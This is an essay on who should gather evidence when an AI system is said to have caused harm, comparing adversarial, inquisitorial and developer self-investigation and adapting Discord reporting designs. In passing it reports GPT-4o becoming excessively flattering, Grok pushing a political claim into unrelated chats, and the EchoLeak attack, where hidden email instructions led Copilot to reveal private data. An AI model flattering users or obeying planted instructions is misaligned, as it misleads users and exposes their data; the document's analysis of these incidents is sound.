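# Who should gather the evidence when an AI system is said to have caused harm: users' own records and the developer's investigation

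## The dispute, the records and the three ways to investigate

A dispute about harm from an AI system begins when someone claims that a chatbot, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser), harmed them. The claim might concern medical advice, a purchase nobody authorised or a leak of private messages. Whoever has to settle the dispute needs to know what input the system had, what output it produced, and why that input led to that output. The developer, which builds the system and usually runs it, controls the servers that hold most of the relevant evidence and may also have to pay for the harm.

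In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe a bromide poisoning they examined without access to the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. The patient, a 60-year-old man, arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, and the top of the normal range is 7.3. From the dates, his doctors worked out that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they could not tell which. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. That answer makes the man's account believable but does not show what reply he received, because replies vary and build on the messages before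 them.

In an invented case where two records disagree, a user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, takes 40 mg and falls ill. Her screenshot shows a reply recommending 40 mg, but the developer's log of the exchange shows 4 mg, followed by a warning. She may have edited the screenshot, someone at the company may have altered the log, or a fault may have corrupted it. Both records could also be accurate. If she pressed a button for a fresh answer, the service may have generated two replies, and she captured one while the developer retrieved the other.

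### Three ways to investigate

Lawyers classify procedures partly by who looks for the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, the parties find and present the evidence, and a neutral decision-maker judges it. In an inquisitorial procedure, a neutral official, such as a judge, directs the search. In French criminal law, for example, the investigating judge gathers evidence about an alleged offence and decides whether to send the accused to trial.

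In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this courtroom distinction to Discord, a chat platform where volunteer moderators handle complaints between members. They classed most of the reporting systems there as inquisitorial, because moderators lead the collection of evidence, and proposed ways to give users more control over it. A Discord moderator is usually not a party to the dispute, but a complaint about a chatbot often goes to the company that made it, whose own staff look up the log, decide what happened and reply. This is self-investigation, in which an organisation investigates harm it may have caused.

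The dosage case would go roughly as follows under the three arrangements. Under adversarial procedure, the user offers her screenshot and the developer offers its log. Each attacks the other's record, and a court decides. Under inquisitorial procedure, an official demands both records and perhaps sends an expert to examine the servers. Under self-investigation, the developer checks its log, finds 4 mg and a warning, and closes the complaint.

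A developer investigating itself is a party to the dispute, so the process is not inquisitorial in the legal sense, though it can look that way to the user because one body controls the search and she waits for the result. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024) explains that a tribunal must be independent of the parties as well as the government. The Court considers how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the body looks independent. A developer's safety staff would have difficulty meeting any of these criteria, however careful they are, because the company hires them, can dismiss them and may owe damages if they find fault with its product.

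Article 6 binds courts, so none of this forbids a company to examine its own product, and there are good reasons for it to do so. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers have complete documentation of their systems and full access for diagnosing a fault. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can include a conversation identifier that lets staff find the relevant logs. The paper also notes that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and that outsiders cannot check an analysis that stays inside the company. Under the Strasbourg case law, a first decision by a body that lacks independence need not violate Article 6 if a court with full jurisdiction later reviews it and cures the defect. By analogy, self-investigation is tolerable as a first step when an independent investigator can repeat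 the work, which requires that the records survive and that the investigator has access to them.

Real legal systems mix the adversarial and inquisitorial models, so it is misleading to call English-speaking courts adversarial and continental European ones inquisitorial, particularly for civil claims such as a user's claim for damages. Cavallini and Cirillo show in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems* that German and Italian law forbid civil judges to introduce facts on their own initiative. Judges there can order some evidence, but only if it bears on facts that the parties have alleged. A German court, for instance, may order someone to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to. Continental judges play a larger role afterwards, when they choose which witnesses to hear and question them, which American lawyers do themselves. In criminal cases, continental judges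 have much wider powers to look for facts.

American judges now manage cases closely before trial, and 95 to 97 per cent of American civil cases end without a trial. The two traditions have grown more alike. *The European Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021), a model code from ELI and UNIDROIT, two bodies that work on harmonising law, follows the same pattern. Under the code, the court must not consider facts that the parties did not introduce, unless their case necessarily implies them, and it may take evidence on its own initiative only exceptionally.

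A user who sues over the dosage in Milan or Munich therefore starts with much the same task as one who sues in California. She must allege what the reply contained and offer evidence for it. In principle, the model code would also give her a right of access to relevant evidence that she can reasonably identify, and the developer could not refuse merely because a document would help her. But she can't identify a document without knowing that such documents exist, and most users have never seen a list of what a developer records.

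### The transcript and the system record

The transcript consists of the words, files and images that the user and the AI system exchanged. She can read, copy or photograph it. The system record is what the developer holds beyond the transcript, and in an ordinary hosted service the user sees little of it. The table below draws mainly on Ezell and colleagues' unusually full inventory of what investigators might need, and applies each item to the dosage case.

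| Part of the system record | What it contains | What it could reveal about the dosage |
|---|---|---|
| Version and sampling settings | The exact model, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the random seed | Whether an investigator can rerun the exchange under the same conditions |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions that the developer places before the conversation | Whether the model had any instruction about medicines |
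| Stored memory | Details carried over from earlier chats | Whether the reply drew on an older conversation about another drug |
| Reasoning traces | Text that the model generates on the way to its answer | Whether 40 mg appeared there before the final reply |
| Filter outputs and safety scores | Results from separate programs that screen messages | Whether a filter added the warning, and at what point |
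| Tool calls and results | Searches, web pages and files that the system used | Whether the figure came from a web page |
| Metadata | Times, session identifiers and component identifiers | Whether the screenshot and the log concern the same reply |
| Change logs | Updates to the model and the software around it | Whether the developer changed something shortly before |
| Staff reviews | Notes by employees who examined the chat | Whether anyone at the company had already noticed a problem |

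Even a user's complete transcript of a conversation can lack the hidden instructions that influenced the chatbot's answers. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change in Grok's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

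The two kinds of record overlap somewhat, because developers let users see parts of the system record. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes a summary of remembered information and a list of sources that may appear under a personalised reply. The summary can omit details, the list may leave out some factors that shaped the reply, and a shared link to the conversation does not include the sources. Switching memory off does not disable certain safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

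Safety scores are harder for users to see. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives retention periods for the consumer versions of its chatbot Claude. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, the company keeps the messages for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so a score can remain on file years after the messages that produced it are deleted.

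Hosting creates most of this imbalance. LM Studio is an application that runs AI models on the user's own computer. According to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), it saves each chat there as a timestamped file with the prompts, the replies, the model used and the configuration presets. Users of such software therefore already hold much of what a hosting company would keep to itself. Even with a hosted service, the user's computer may contain a copy of the transcript. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that investigators could recover deleted chat history from the device, though the recovered history does not show what is on OpenAI's servers.

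With agents, the transcript covers a smaller share of what happened. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private information, without the user doing anything. The victim might therefore have no relevant conversation to photograph. To diagnose such an attack properly, investigators would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the history of Microsoft's defences. The public advisories left out the sensitive parts of this evidence.

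The developer may not have all the evidence either. The user knows which accounts and permissions she gave an agent and how she had set up her browser. Companies whose tools the agent used may also have logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) says that logs kept by the deployer, the business that offers the agent to users, may be more useful for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs may reveal more about the tool's own effects.

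### Four questions a record may have to answer

People who argue over a chat log often run together questions that need different evidence:

- Did the service send these words?
- Is this the whole conversation?
- Which system produced them?
- Did the system's design cause the harm?

Whether the service sent the words is a matter of authentication, which means showing that a record is what its presenter says it is. In the dosage case, this is the dispute over 40 mg and 4 mg. Even if everyone accepts that the service sent the user a reply with 40 mg in it, the screenshot may have cut off a warning below it. Earlier in the conversation, she may have asked for the dose for a horse, or asked the chatbot to write dialogue for a careless doctor in a novel. Only the rest of the conversation can rule these out, and it may span a long time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive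 conversations* (2026) describes safety updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually from subtle or evolving cues. With a system like that, the same question can get a different answer depending on what came earlier.

A complete and genuine transcript may still not show which model wrote the replies. Attribution, which means showing which model, version and settings produced an output, has become harder as services switch between models. In September 2025 OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, described a safety routing system under test, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could send individual messages to another model. Turley added that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. But someone who takes a screenshot of a dosage has probably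 not thought to ask, and two neighbouring replies in the screenshot may come from different models.

The question about design requires the most evidence from outside the transcript. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data and hidden instructions; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page; and cognitive errors, meaning visible failures in handling a task. The term "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind. Any of these causes could have produced the 40 mg figure. The training data may have contained a wrong dose, or the model may have read "4.0" on a correct page and dropped the decimal point. No log records whether the user took 40 mg because of the reply, or whether that amount made her ill.

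Full access does not guarantee an answer, even to questions about the system itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although the company had all its own records, its explanation was tentative. It said that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

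## What theory and experiments say about letting the parties gather evidence

Economists disagree about whether a court learns more from two biased parties or from one neutral investigator. Gordon Tullock, an economist who preferred inquisitorial procedure, argued for it with a numerical example, which Zywicki quotes in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. In Tullock's adversarial case, each side supplies 45 per cent of the resources and the government supplies 10. The side in the wrong spends its share on misleading the court, so 55 per cent of the resources go towards the correct result. In his inquisitorial case, the government supplies 90 per cent and each party 5, so 95 per cent go towards the correct result.

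Tullock admitted that his belief in the accuracy of European courts was "not an estimate based on real data". His example also assumes that the parties have equal budgets. If a user instead supplies 5 per cent of the resources, a developer 85 per cent and the court 10 per cent, then 95 per cent of the resources go towards establishing the truth when the developer is right, but only 15 per cent when the user is right. Tullock also assumed that the official wants the truth and searches as productively as the parties do. Most later models depart from one of these assumptions.

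### Why a party may search harder than an official

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered how to motivate an investigator when nobody can observe her effort and her reward can depend only on the decision. A single official investigating the dosage complaint might find a stored reply that supports the user, then a warning that supports the developer. The two cancel out, so her superiors cannot distinguish her thorough inquiry from no inquiry. If they reward her only when an inquiry changes the outcome, she does better to stop after the first discovery or hide the second. Two advocates avoid this problem because each gains when the decision moves her client's way, and so has a reason to keep looking for evidence on that side.

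An employee who checks complaints for the developer gets even less reward for finding evidence that helps the user. She may keep looking anyway, out of professional pride or a wish to fix a dangerous fault before it hurts someone else, but the argument from rewards gives no reason to count on this.

The second argument for party presentation concerns what an arbitrator can infer when the evidence is inconclusive. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) found that party presentation is strictly better than investigation by the arbitrator, even when an investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. It is better because the arbitrator can choose which party bears the burden of proof and therefore loses if nobody proves anything.

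In a simplified example, the user and the developer are equally likely to be right. The user has a 20 per cent chance of holding proof if she is right, and the developer has an 80 per cent chance if it is right. Nobody can forge proof, but each side can hide proof that hurts it. If neither side produces any, the arbitrator should find for the user, because a developer that was right would probably have produced proof. The arbitrator then errs only when the developer is right and has no proof, which happens in 10 per cent of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone is assumed to have a 50 per cent chance of finding the truth, the average of the parties' chances. This arbitrator must guess in the other half of cases, and so errs in 25 per cent of all cases.

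In a 1996 draft, Shin attributes the advantage of letting the parties gather evidence to increasing returns, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more a further improvement helps the arbitrator. In the example, suppose the user has a 50 per cent chance of holding proof. Raising the developer's chance from 20 to 30 per cent doesn't change the error rate, because the arbitrator still puts the burden on the user. Raising it from 50 to 60 per cent cuts the error rate from 25 to 20 per cent. When the arbitrator investigates alone, a ten-point increase in the chance of finding proof always cuts the error rate by five points. If both parties have the same chance of holding proof, the two procedures are equally accurate in this simple version.

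This works only if the arbitrator knows which party is better informed, which is rarely hard to tell when the dispute concerns the system record. The assumption that nobody can forge proof is much harder to accept, since the user can edit a screenshot and the developer controls its own database.

### When one side can afford more searching

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treated adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as two ways of estimating an unknown quantity. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party (an "extremal" estimator), while their inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. The parties are better informed, but the inquisitorial official is neutral, and neither procedure is better in every case.

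An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the parties' resources. Suppose each piece of evidence is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the truth is the average, 0.5. High numbers favour the user and low numbers favour the developer. The user searches *m* times and shows her highest number, which averages *m*/(*m* + 1). The developer searches *n* times and shows its lowest, which averages 1/(*n* + 1). A naive court takes the midpoint of the two numbers it is shown.

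| User's searches | Developer's searches | User shows, on average | Developer shows, on average | Expected midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.255 |

When the user searches once and the developer nine times, the court's estimate is 0.30, even though both sides report only genuine numbers. Cutting the developer's searches from nine to four raises the estimate by only 0.05, while increasing the user's from one to four raises it by 0.15. At least with evidence of this kind, helping the weaker party search does more good than restraining the stronger one.

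With equal resources, the better procedure depends on how much evidence there is. If each side searches four times, the midpoint typically misses the truth by slightly more than the average of eight neutral searches does (the standard deviations are 0.115 and 0.102). If each side searches twenty times, the midpoint is more accurate than the average of forty neutral searches (0.032 against 0.046). The most extreme values in a large sample lie close to the limits of 0 and 1, so the point halfway between them varies very little. Evidence without such firm limits would behave differently.

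A court that knew how many times each side had searched could correct the estimate. With one search against nine, it would add 0.20. Parties don't usually volunteer this number, and it matters a good deal in a dispute about a chatbot, where a search can mean sending the disputed question again, as the doctors in the bromide case did with ChatGPT 3.5. A user might try it a few times by hand, perhaps on a newer model, while a developer could run it thousands of times on the original version and present the most cautious reply. If each side had to hand over all its runs, the court could average them, and the difference in the number of runs would matter less.

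Some models are more optimistic about naive courts. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) reviews several, starting with Milgrom and Roberts (1986), who showed that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the decision she would have reached with full information. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) extended the result to a jury that starts out biased and mistakes selected evidence for a random sample. Farmer and Pecorino then changed the model so that the bias multiplied the jury's estimate instead of adding to it. In their version the bias survived, and the parties' evidence could even make it worse. So even when both parties can produce evidence, the optimistic result depends on how the jury's bias is modeled.

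Money also limits who can produce evidence. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that any given level of justice costs society less under adversarial procedure. But under that procedure each party's wealth limits its investigation, which can lead to large inequalities, while under inquisitorial procedure the state controls all the spending. A single user with a modest claim has little reason to hire a forensic expert, whatever the records might show.

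### Exaggeration, cross-examination and rival explanations

Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009) dropped the assumption that evidence is always genuine. In their model, two parties know the true amount of damages, but an arbiter does not. Presenting evidence has a fixed cost, and distorting it costs extra, at a rate that rises with the size of the distortion.

If the average claim of this kind is worth $10,000 and testifying costs $2,000, then in equilibrium neither party testifies when the true amount is between $8,000 and $12,000, because the likely gain does not cover the cost. The arbiter then awards $10,000. If the true amount is $15,000, only the user testifies, and she claims about $15,980. The arbiter knows how much it pays to exaggerate, so he marks the claim down and awards exactly $15,000. The exaggeration costs money even though it misleads nobody.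 An honest claim of $15,000 would have earned her only about $14,050, because the arbiter would have marked it down too.

Under inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter announces in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both. This works better than adversarial procedure when accuracy matters very little, because the arbiter can refuse all testimony to save the expense, or when it matters a great deal, because the arbiter can require testimony in every case. When accuracy matters moderately, adversarial procedure can do better, because parties testify only in unusual cases. The 2011 version adds an exception: when exaggeration is expensive and testifying is cheap, inquisitorial procedure works better regardless of how much accuracy matters. The arbiter can call both parties, and each exaggerates less because its testimony carries less weight.

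The arbiter can correct an exaggerated claim only because exaggerating is expensive, which limits how far a party will go. Changing 4 mg to 40 mg in a screenshot takes almost no money or effort, so a court can't work out the original figure in the same way. At the opposite extreme, falsifying evidence is so expensive that the truth is effectively public. Authenticated records move a dispute towards that extreme, whoever gathers the evidence, and this is the best theoretical argument for them. They don't address the model's other assumption, that both parties know the truth. A user who has never seen the system prompt or the filter outputs doesn't know whether they help her.

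Parties can also mislead with genuine evidence by leaving some of it out. The traditional remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions whoever presented the evidence. In the model in Fluet and Lanzi (2026), *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, cross-examination on its own makes decisions worse. The model resembles Shin's, except that the parties decide how much to invest in searching and the evidence may come in more than one piece. A cross-examiner tries to show that the other side withheld something, but the questions sometimes make an honest witness look dishonest.

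In a simplified version of their result, 100 users present similar screenshots, and 70 of them have good claims. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. With it, the developer's lawyers design questions that all 30 undeserving users fail, but they also push until 30 deserving users fail. Half of the 60 users who fail have good claims, and with the odds even, the court gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. It still makes 30 mistakes, but all of them now hurt people with good claims. Users who foresee this put less effort into gathering evidence, so the court ends up less informed than without cross-examination.

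Fluet and Lanzi found that the damage shrinks if the witness's own lawyer can ask follow-up questions, and that questioning by the court can serve the same purpose. The combination produces useful information, although some discouragement remains. A user whom the developer accuses of cropping a screenshot should therefore have a chance to explain it. If she has no lawyer, a neutral official would have to ask the questions.

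Even parties with identical evidence can disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a trial in which everyone has seen all the evidence and each side offers an explanation of it. If the court can always tell which explanation fits the evidence better, both sides have to offer the best one, because a slanted one would lose. If the court makes errors, each side slants its explanation, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a bigger win.

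How much this matters depends on the court's discernment, which the model represents with a number, λ. If the user's explanation fits the evidence twice as well as the developer's, the user wins with probability 2^λ/(2^λ + 1), which is one half at λ = 0, two thirds at λ = 1 and eight ninths at λ = 3. An imperfect court can favour the party with the less likely and more extreme explanation, but this bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court becomes more discerning.

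This worry is realistic when the question is why a model produced 40 mg. Two experts could read the same complete log, one blaming the training data and the other a misread web page, and few judges could say which account is better. Froeb and colleagues note that appointing a neutral expert is probably the reform that critics of American adversarial justice propose most often. The case for a neutral expert is stronger for explaining the model's behaviour than for reporting what a transcript contains.

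### Experiments on finding the facts

Laboratory experiments are useful because the researchers know the truth and can count how often a procedure reveals it. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and co-authors report the most relevant experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). In their adversarial version, two parties controlled the search for facts and their presentation, while a "referee" stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the search and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

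One participant, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that discredited him. The researchers varied what his opponent, "Mr. Right", knew. When the information was private, only Mr. Wrong knew the fact, and inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When the information was correlated, Mr. Right received a clue about what the fact was, and adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

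Correlated information in this sense is much less than equal access, since Mr. Right had only a clue to what the fact might be. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that a party can use control of the questioning only if he has some idea what to ask, and once he does, he has more reason than the referee to press the point.

The same research programme gives some reason to doubt Shin's model. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, looked at cases in which the decisive fact never came out, where Shin's arbitrator gains from reasoning about the burden of proof. The laboratory participants who decided these cases did not reason that way, and those in the adversarial version were more inclined than the others to split the disputed amount equally. In a 2004 analysis of such cases, Block and Parker found that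 inquisitorial decisions were more accurate. If real judges behave like these participants, adversarial procedure loses much of its theoretical advantage unless the law spells out who bears the burden.

Other experiments favour competition between the parties. In 1972 Thibaut and colleagues simulated adversarial procedure by having two people present the facts of a case, and inquisitorial procedure by having one person present them. Using two presenters reduced the influence of the decision-makers' initial bias. Boudreau and McCubbins reported in 2008 that competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved jurors' decisions. Both findings concern how evidence reaches the decision-maker more than who could obtain it.

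*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, by Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), examined the search for evidence and varied how strongly the available facts favoured one side. Advocates whose clients had the weaker facts searched harder than neutral investigators did. That helps a user whose evidence looks weak at first. It also means that a party with a bad case can make the evidence look more balanced than it is, which is close to Tullock's complaint.

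### Whether people think the procedure is fair

A procedure may be worth having because people accept its decisions, even if it is no more accurate than the alternatives. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, made this argument influential in *Procedural Justice* (1975). Participants in their simulated disputes tended to rate adversarial procedure as fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because people value control over how their own case is presented. A user has no such control when she receives only a two-line reply saying that the company has reviewed her conversation.

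Their participants were mostly American and may simply have preferred what they were used to. A follow-up by Lind and colleagues in 1978 found a similar preference in France and West Germany, where courts work differently. But when Leung and Lind compared American and Hong Kong Chinese students in 1986, the Chinese students did not share the Americans' preference for adversarial procedure. A company with users all over the world can't assume that they all want to argue their own cases.

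The claim that control over the evidence reconciles losers to the outcome is also in doubt. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice adversarial procedure produced depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not. If that holds for complaints about AI systems, giving users control over the evidence will not reconcile those who lose. A neutral investigator might do better, but the finding does not support using one who works for the developer.

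### The transcript and the system record

The experiment by Block and co-authors has different implications for the two kinds of record. Both the user and the developer may hold the transcript. If the developer produces a log showing 4 mg, the user can compare it with her screenshot, notice that a message is missing and ask about the second reply she generated. If she has cropped her screenshot, the developer can notice the gap by checking its log. Adversarial procedure did better in the experiment under these conditions, where each side can expose what the other leaves out. The Discord messages that Wang and colleagues had in mind are often of this kind too, since both sender and recipient can see them.

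Usually only the developer can see the system's records. A user who has never heard of a routing system will not ask whether one sent her question to another model, and her lawyer may not either. Inquisitorial procedure did better in these conditions, with a referee who could direct the search without relying on the other party's suspicions. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) reaches a compatible conclusion from a model of legal costs in which procedures range from adversarial to inquisitorial. In that model, the better a court is at obtaining and evaluating evidence, relative to the parties, the more weight its own inquiries should carry. An official who can demand server logs and has the staff to read them has a large advantage over a user, while a judge without technical help may have very little.

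The boundary can move, however, because a clue reversed the experimental result. A developer that published a list of the records it keeps, with a description of each, would give users something like the clue Mr. Right received. The user in the dosage case could then ask for the filter output for one reply and object if the developer sent something else. Publishing the list would cost far less than giving every user access to the records, and would reveal less about other people and the company's defences. The list would not reveal an undocumented log or help a user who cannot understand it.

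This research doesn't support leaving the inquiry to the developer. The referee in the laboratory had no stake in the result, and the official in the economists' models usually wants an accurate decision at a reasonable cost. A developer that investigates itself has private information and also controls the search, as if Mr. Wrong had also been the referee. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

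A transcript can also become private. A user who deleted the conversation, or whose agent exchanged messages with other software while she was away, may have no copy to compare with the developer's, which would leave her in the same position as with the system record.

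## The argument for user-held evidence in online reporting, and its premises

A user who still has her copy of a conversation needs a way to present it that a decision-maker can trust. Wang and colleagues developed a set of such methods in their study of Discord. In a typical case there, one member accuses another of harassment in private messages, which the community's moderators cannot open.

The researchers interviewed five moderators, for 93 minutes on average, and seven users, for 47 minutes. Two of the researchers separately read the transcripts alongside earlier work on Discord, using concepts from legal scholarship such as documentary evidence and procedural justice. They then drafted new designs and used threat modelling to ask who might abuse each one and how. Twelve interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The label "inquisitorial" is also more an interpretation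 than a finding, because the researchers took the word from legal theory and looked for practices that fitted it.

### What moderators do with a report

In one community, a member reports a problem by opening a ticket and identifying the message that caused it. The moderators then look for the evidence themselves, and usually go back to the member only if someone has deleted it or the incident happened in private messages. Many communities run bots that copy every edited or deleted message into a channel for moderators. One member who accidentally posted a gift link and deleted it had to ask the moderators to delete their copy too.

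Moderators are warier of evidence from private conversations. One said, "I usually ignore the messages that have the edited tag", although an edit may only correct a typo. Another asks both parties for screenshots and usually takes no action if both refuse.

Users have little say in the rest of the process. Moderators sometimes contact witnesses or the accused without the consent of the person who complained. Many communities don't allow anonymous reports, and a user who thinks a particular moderator is biased often cannot avoid that moderator. One woman expected that a moderator who knew her sex would dismiss her report as oversensitive. Punished members typically learn which rule they broke but not in which message, and have to appeal to find out.

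### The case for giving users more control

Wang and colleagues argue that users deserve to see what evidence moderators gather and to influence the process. They take a normative view of procedural justice, in which impartiality and respect for individual rights matter whatever the outcome. On that view, it matters little that Hong Kong students lacked the American preference for adversarial procedure, or that losers may resent such a procedure. But a neutral official who showed both sides the evidence and listened to their objections could satisfy the normative view without either side gathering anything, so it gives less support to user-held evidence than it seems to.

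The privacy argument is more specific to user control. Someone who controls the evidence can withhold a message when the harm of exposing it would outweigh its value as proof. Wang and colleagues make this point conceptually and do not claim that real inquisitorial courts protect privacy less than adversarial ones. An earlier study with the same lead author, *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?*, draws on interviews with 16 users of end-to-end encrypted platforms, where the company cannot read the messages. The difficulty of giving enough evidence while keeping some privacy affected whether they reported abuse, to whom, and how much they revealed.

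For a chatbot user, the strength of this argument depends on who receives the evidence. The developer of a hosted chatbot already has the conversation, so withholding part of it from the complaints team protects the user only from employees who wouldn't otherwise have read it. Withholding it protects her much more when she takes the complaint to a court or an outside investigator.

Wang and colleagues describe the research on accuracy as mixed. They argue for user control on the familiar ground that parties search harder for evidence than officials do, and here the officials are volunteers with little time or training. They add that adversarial procedure requires both parties to have equal access to tools for gathering and authenticating evidence. A chatbot user might have that for the transcript but would have far less access for the system record.

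They favour a hybrid in which moderators still run the investigation but users control more of the evidence. Community administrators are unlikely to give up their authority, and a fully adversarial process would require more work than volunteers can manage.

The hybrid also lacks an opponent, who provides much of what makes a court adversarial. A defendant in court learns of the claim and can attack the evidence. On Discord, telling the accused may provoke retaliation, and a ban deters little when he can open a new account. One moderator recalled two feuding members who each made about 100 extra accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to make the user's evidence reliable without depending on the accused to expose its flaws. That gives up part of the economic case for adversarial procedure, since Dewatripont and Tirole's argument depends on having an advocate on each side. This is less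 of a problem for a complaint against an AI developer, because the company cannot evade it by opening a new account and has lawyers and logs with which to answer.

### Designs for disclosing a conversation

The proposals for disclosure cover four choices: which messages are relevant, how much of each to show, who may see them, and who decides.

A reporting system could limit the evidence to the most recent messages, everything within a set period, or only the messages from certain people. It could also include every conversation between the two members involved, because some arguments start in a public channel and move to private messages. Platforms already use cruder rules. Google Chat gives its moderators the 50 most recent messages and Facebook Messenger gives 30, while moderators of the game *League of Legends* receive the full chat log of a match. A fixed number can expose private messages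 unrelated to the dispute and still miss how it began.

Within that scope, the user could leave a message out, show only its sender and time, or hide particular words. Times alone may be enough when the complaint is that someone sent an overwhelming number of messages. Software could also report a message's length or whether it contains a certain keyword, and a language model could answer a question such as who started the dispute. Wang and colleagues warn that the model might invent an answer or follow instructions hidden in the messages, so the user should check its answer before sending it. They also say that using a model works only if the user trusts it. This presumably rules out using a chatbot to answer questions about a complaint against it.

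Limits on access would let the user choose which moderators see the evidence, for how long, or how many times. In one community, moderators save in a separate channel a transcript of every report they close, and the transcript may stay there after it is no longer needed.

The remaining choice is how much the user controls. Moderators could read whatever they like, or the user could decide everything, but most of the designs fall in between. The system might include the last 50 messages and let her change the number. To hide a word, she might select it and have the software replace it with a standard label such as "home address", so that she can't replace an ordinary word with a description that changes the meaning.

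Any such control makes it easier for users to mislead by disclosing selectively, for example by leaving out their own insults. The main remedy Wang and colleagues propose is disclosure in stages. In the dosage case, the user might submit the reply recommending 40 mg and black out six earlier messages about her health. If a reviewer needed the message just before her question, the reviewer would ask for only that message, explain why and tell her what would happen if she refused. She could refuse, but her evidence would become less credible, and the reviewer could dismiss the complaint if the hidden message was central to it. Another participant in the conversation could also check the blacked-out parts and flag any that looked suspicious, without revealing what they contained.

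### Designs for proving that a conversation happened

Wang and colleagues divide authentication into two tasks. Identity attribution establishes that the accounts in the conversation belong to the people in the dispute, and message authentication establishes that the words are unaltered and came from the claimed sender. A screenshot does neither well. One moderator caught an edited image because the font and spacing were slightly wrong, mistakes a more careful forger would have avoided. Even an unedited screenshot can mislead if someone has set up a fake account with another member's name and picture.

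The simplest solution is verified forwarding, in which the platform would label a forwarded message with the author's account identifier and the original time. Most messaging services already let users forward messages, but WhatsApp does not show the original author or time, and Signal does not mark the message as forwarded. In an anonymous report, the label would confirm which party was the reporter and which was the accused without naming either.

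If the platform offers no such feature, a separate tool could record the user's screen. It would scroll through the conversation, open each participant's profile to show the account identifier, and send the recording straight to the moderators so the user could not edit it. The user could still change the text in her browser before the recording began. Moderators sometimes guard against this by asking the user to refresh the page during the recording, which reloads the conversation from the server.

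Neither method helps with a voice chat or a message that has disappeared. For these, Wang and colleagues suggest a sliding window. The system would keep only the most recent content, such as the last 30 seconds of audio or the last ten messages, and save it when someone made a report. If no recording exists, moderators have to rely on witnesses, whom they can sometimes identify from a log of who joined and left.

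Wang and colleagues did not build or test a working version of this. Their interviews make the problems credible, but their work does not show whether disclosure in stages would improve decisions or whether upset users would tolerate it.

### Four premises

Wang and colleagues state two assumptions behind the designs: that the platform is trustworthy, and that users and moderators can do only what the interface allows. The setting adds the assumptions that the accused is another person and that someone neutral, usually the platform, can vouch for the messages.

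| Premise | Harassment report on Discord | Complaint against an AI developer | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform is a trusted bystander | Discord stores the messages and seldom has a stake in the quarrel | The developer stores the messages and may have to pay for the harm | No |
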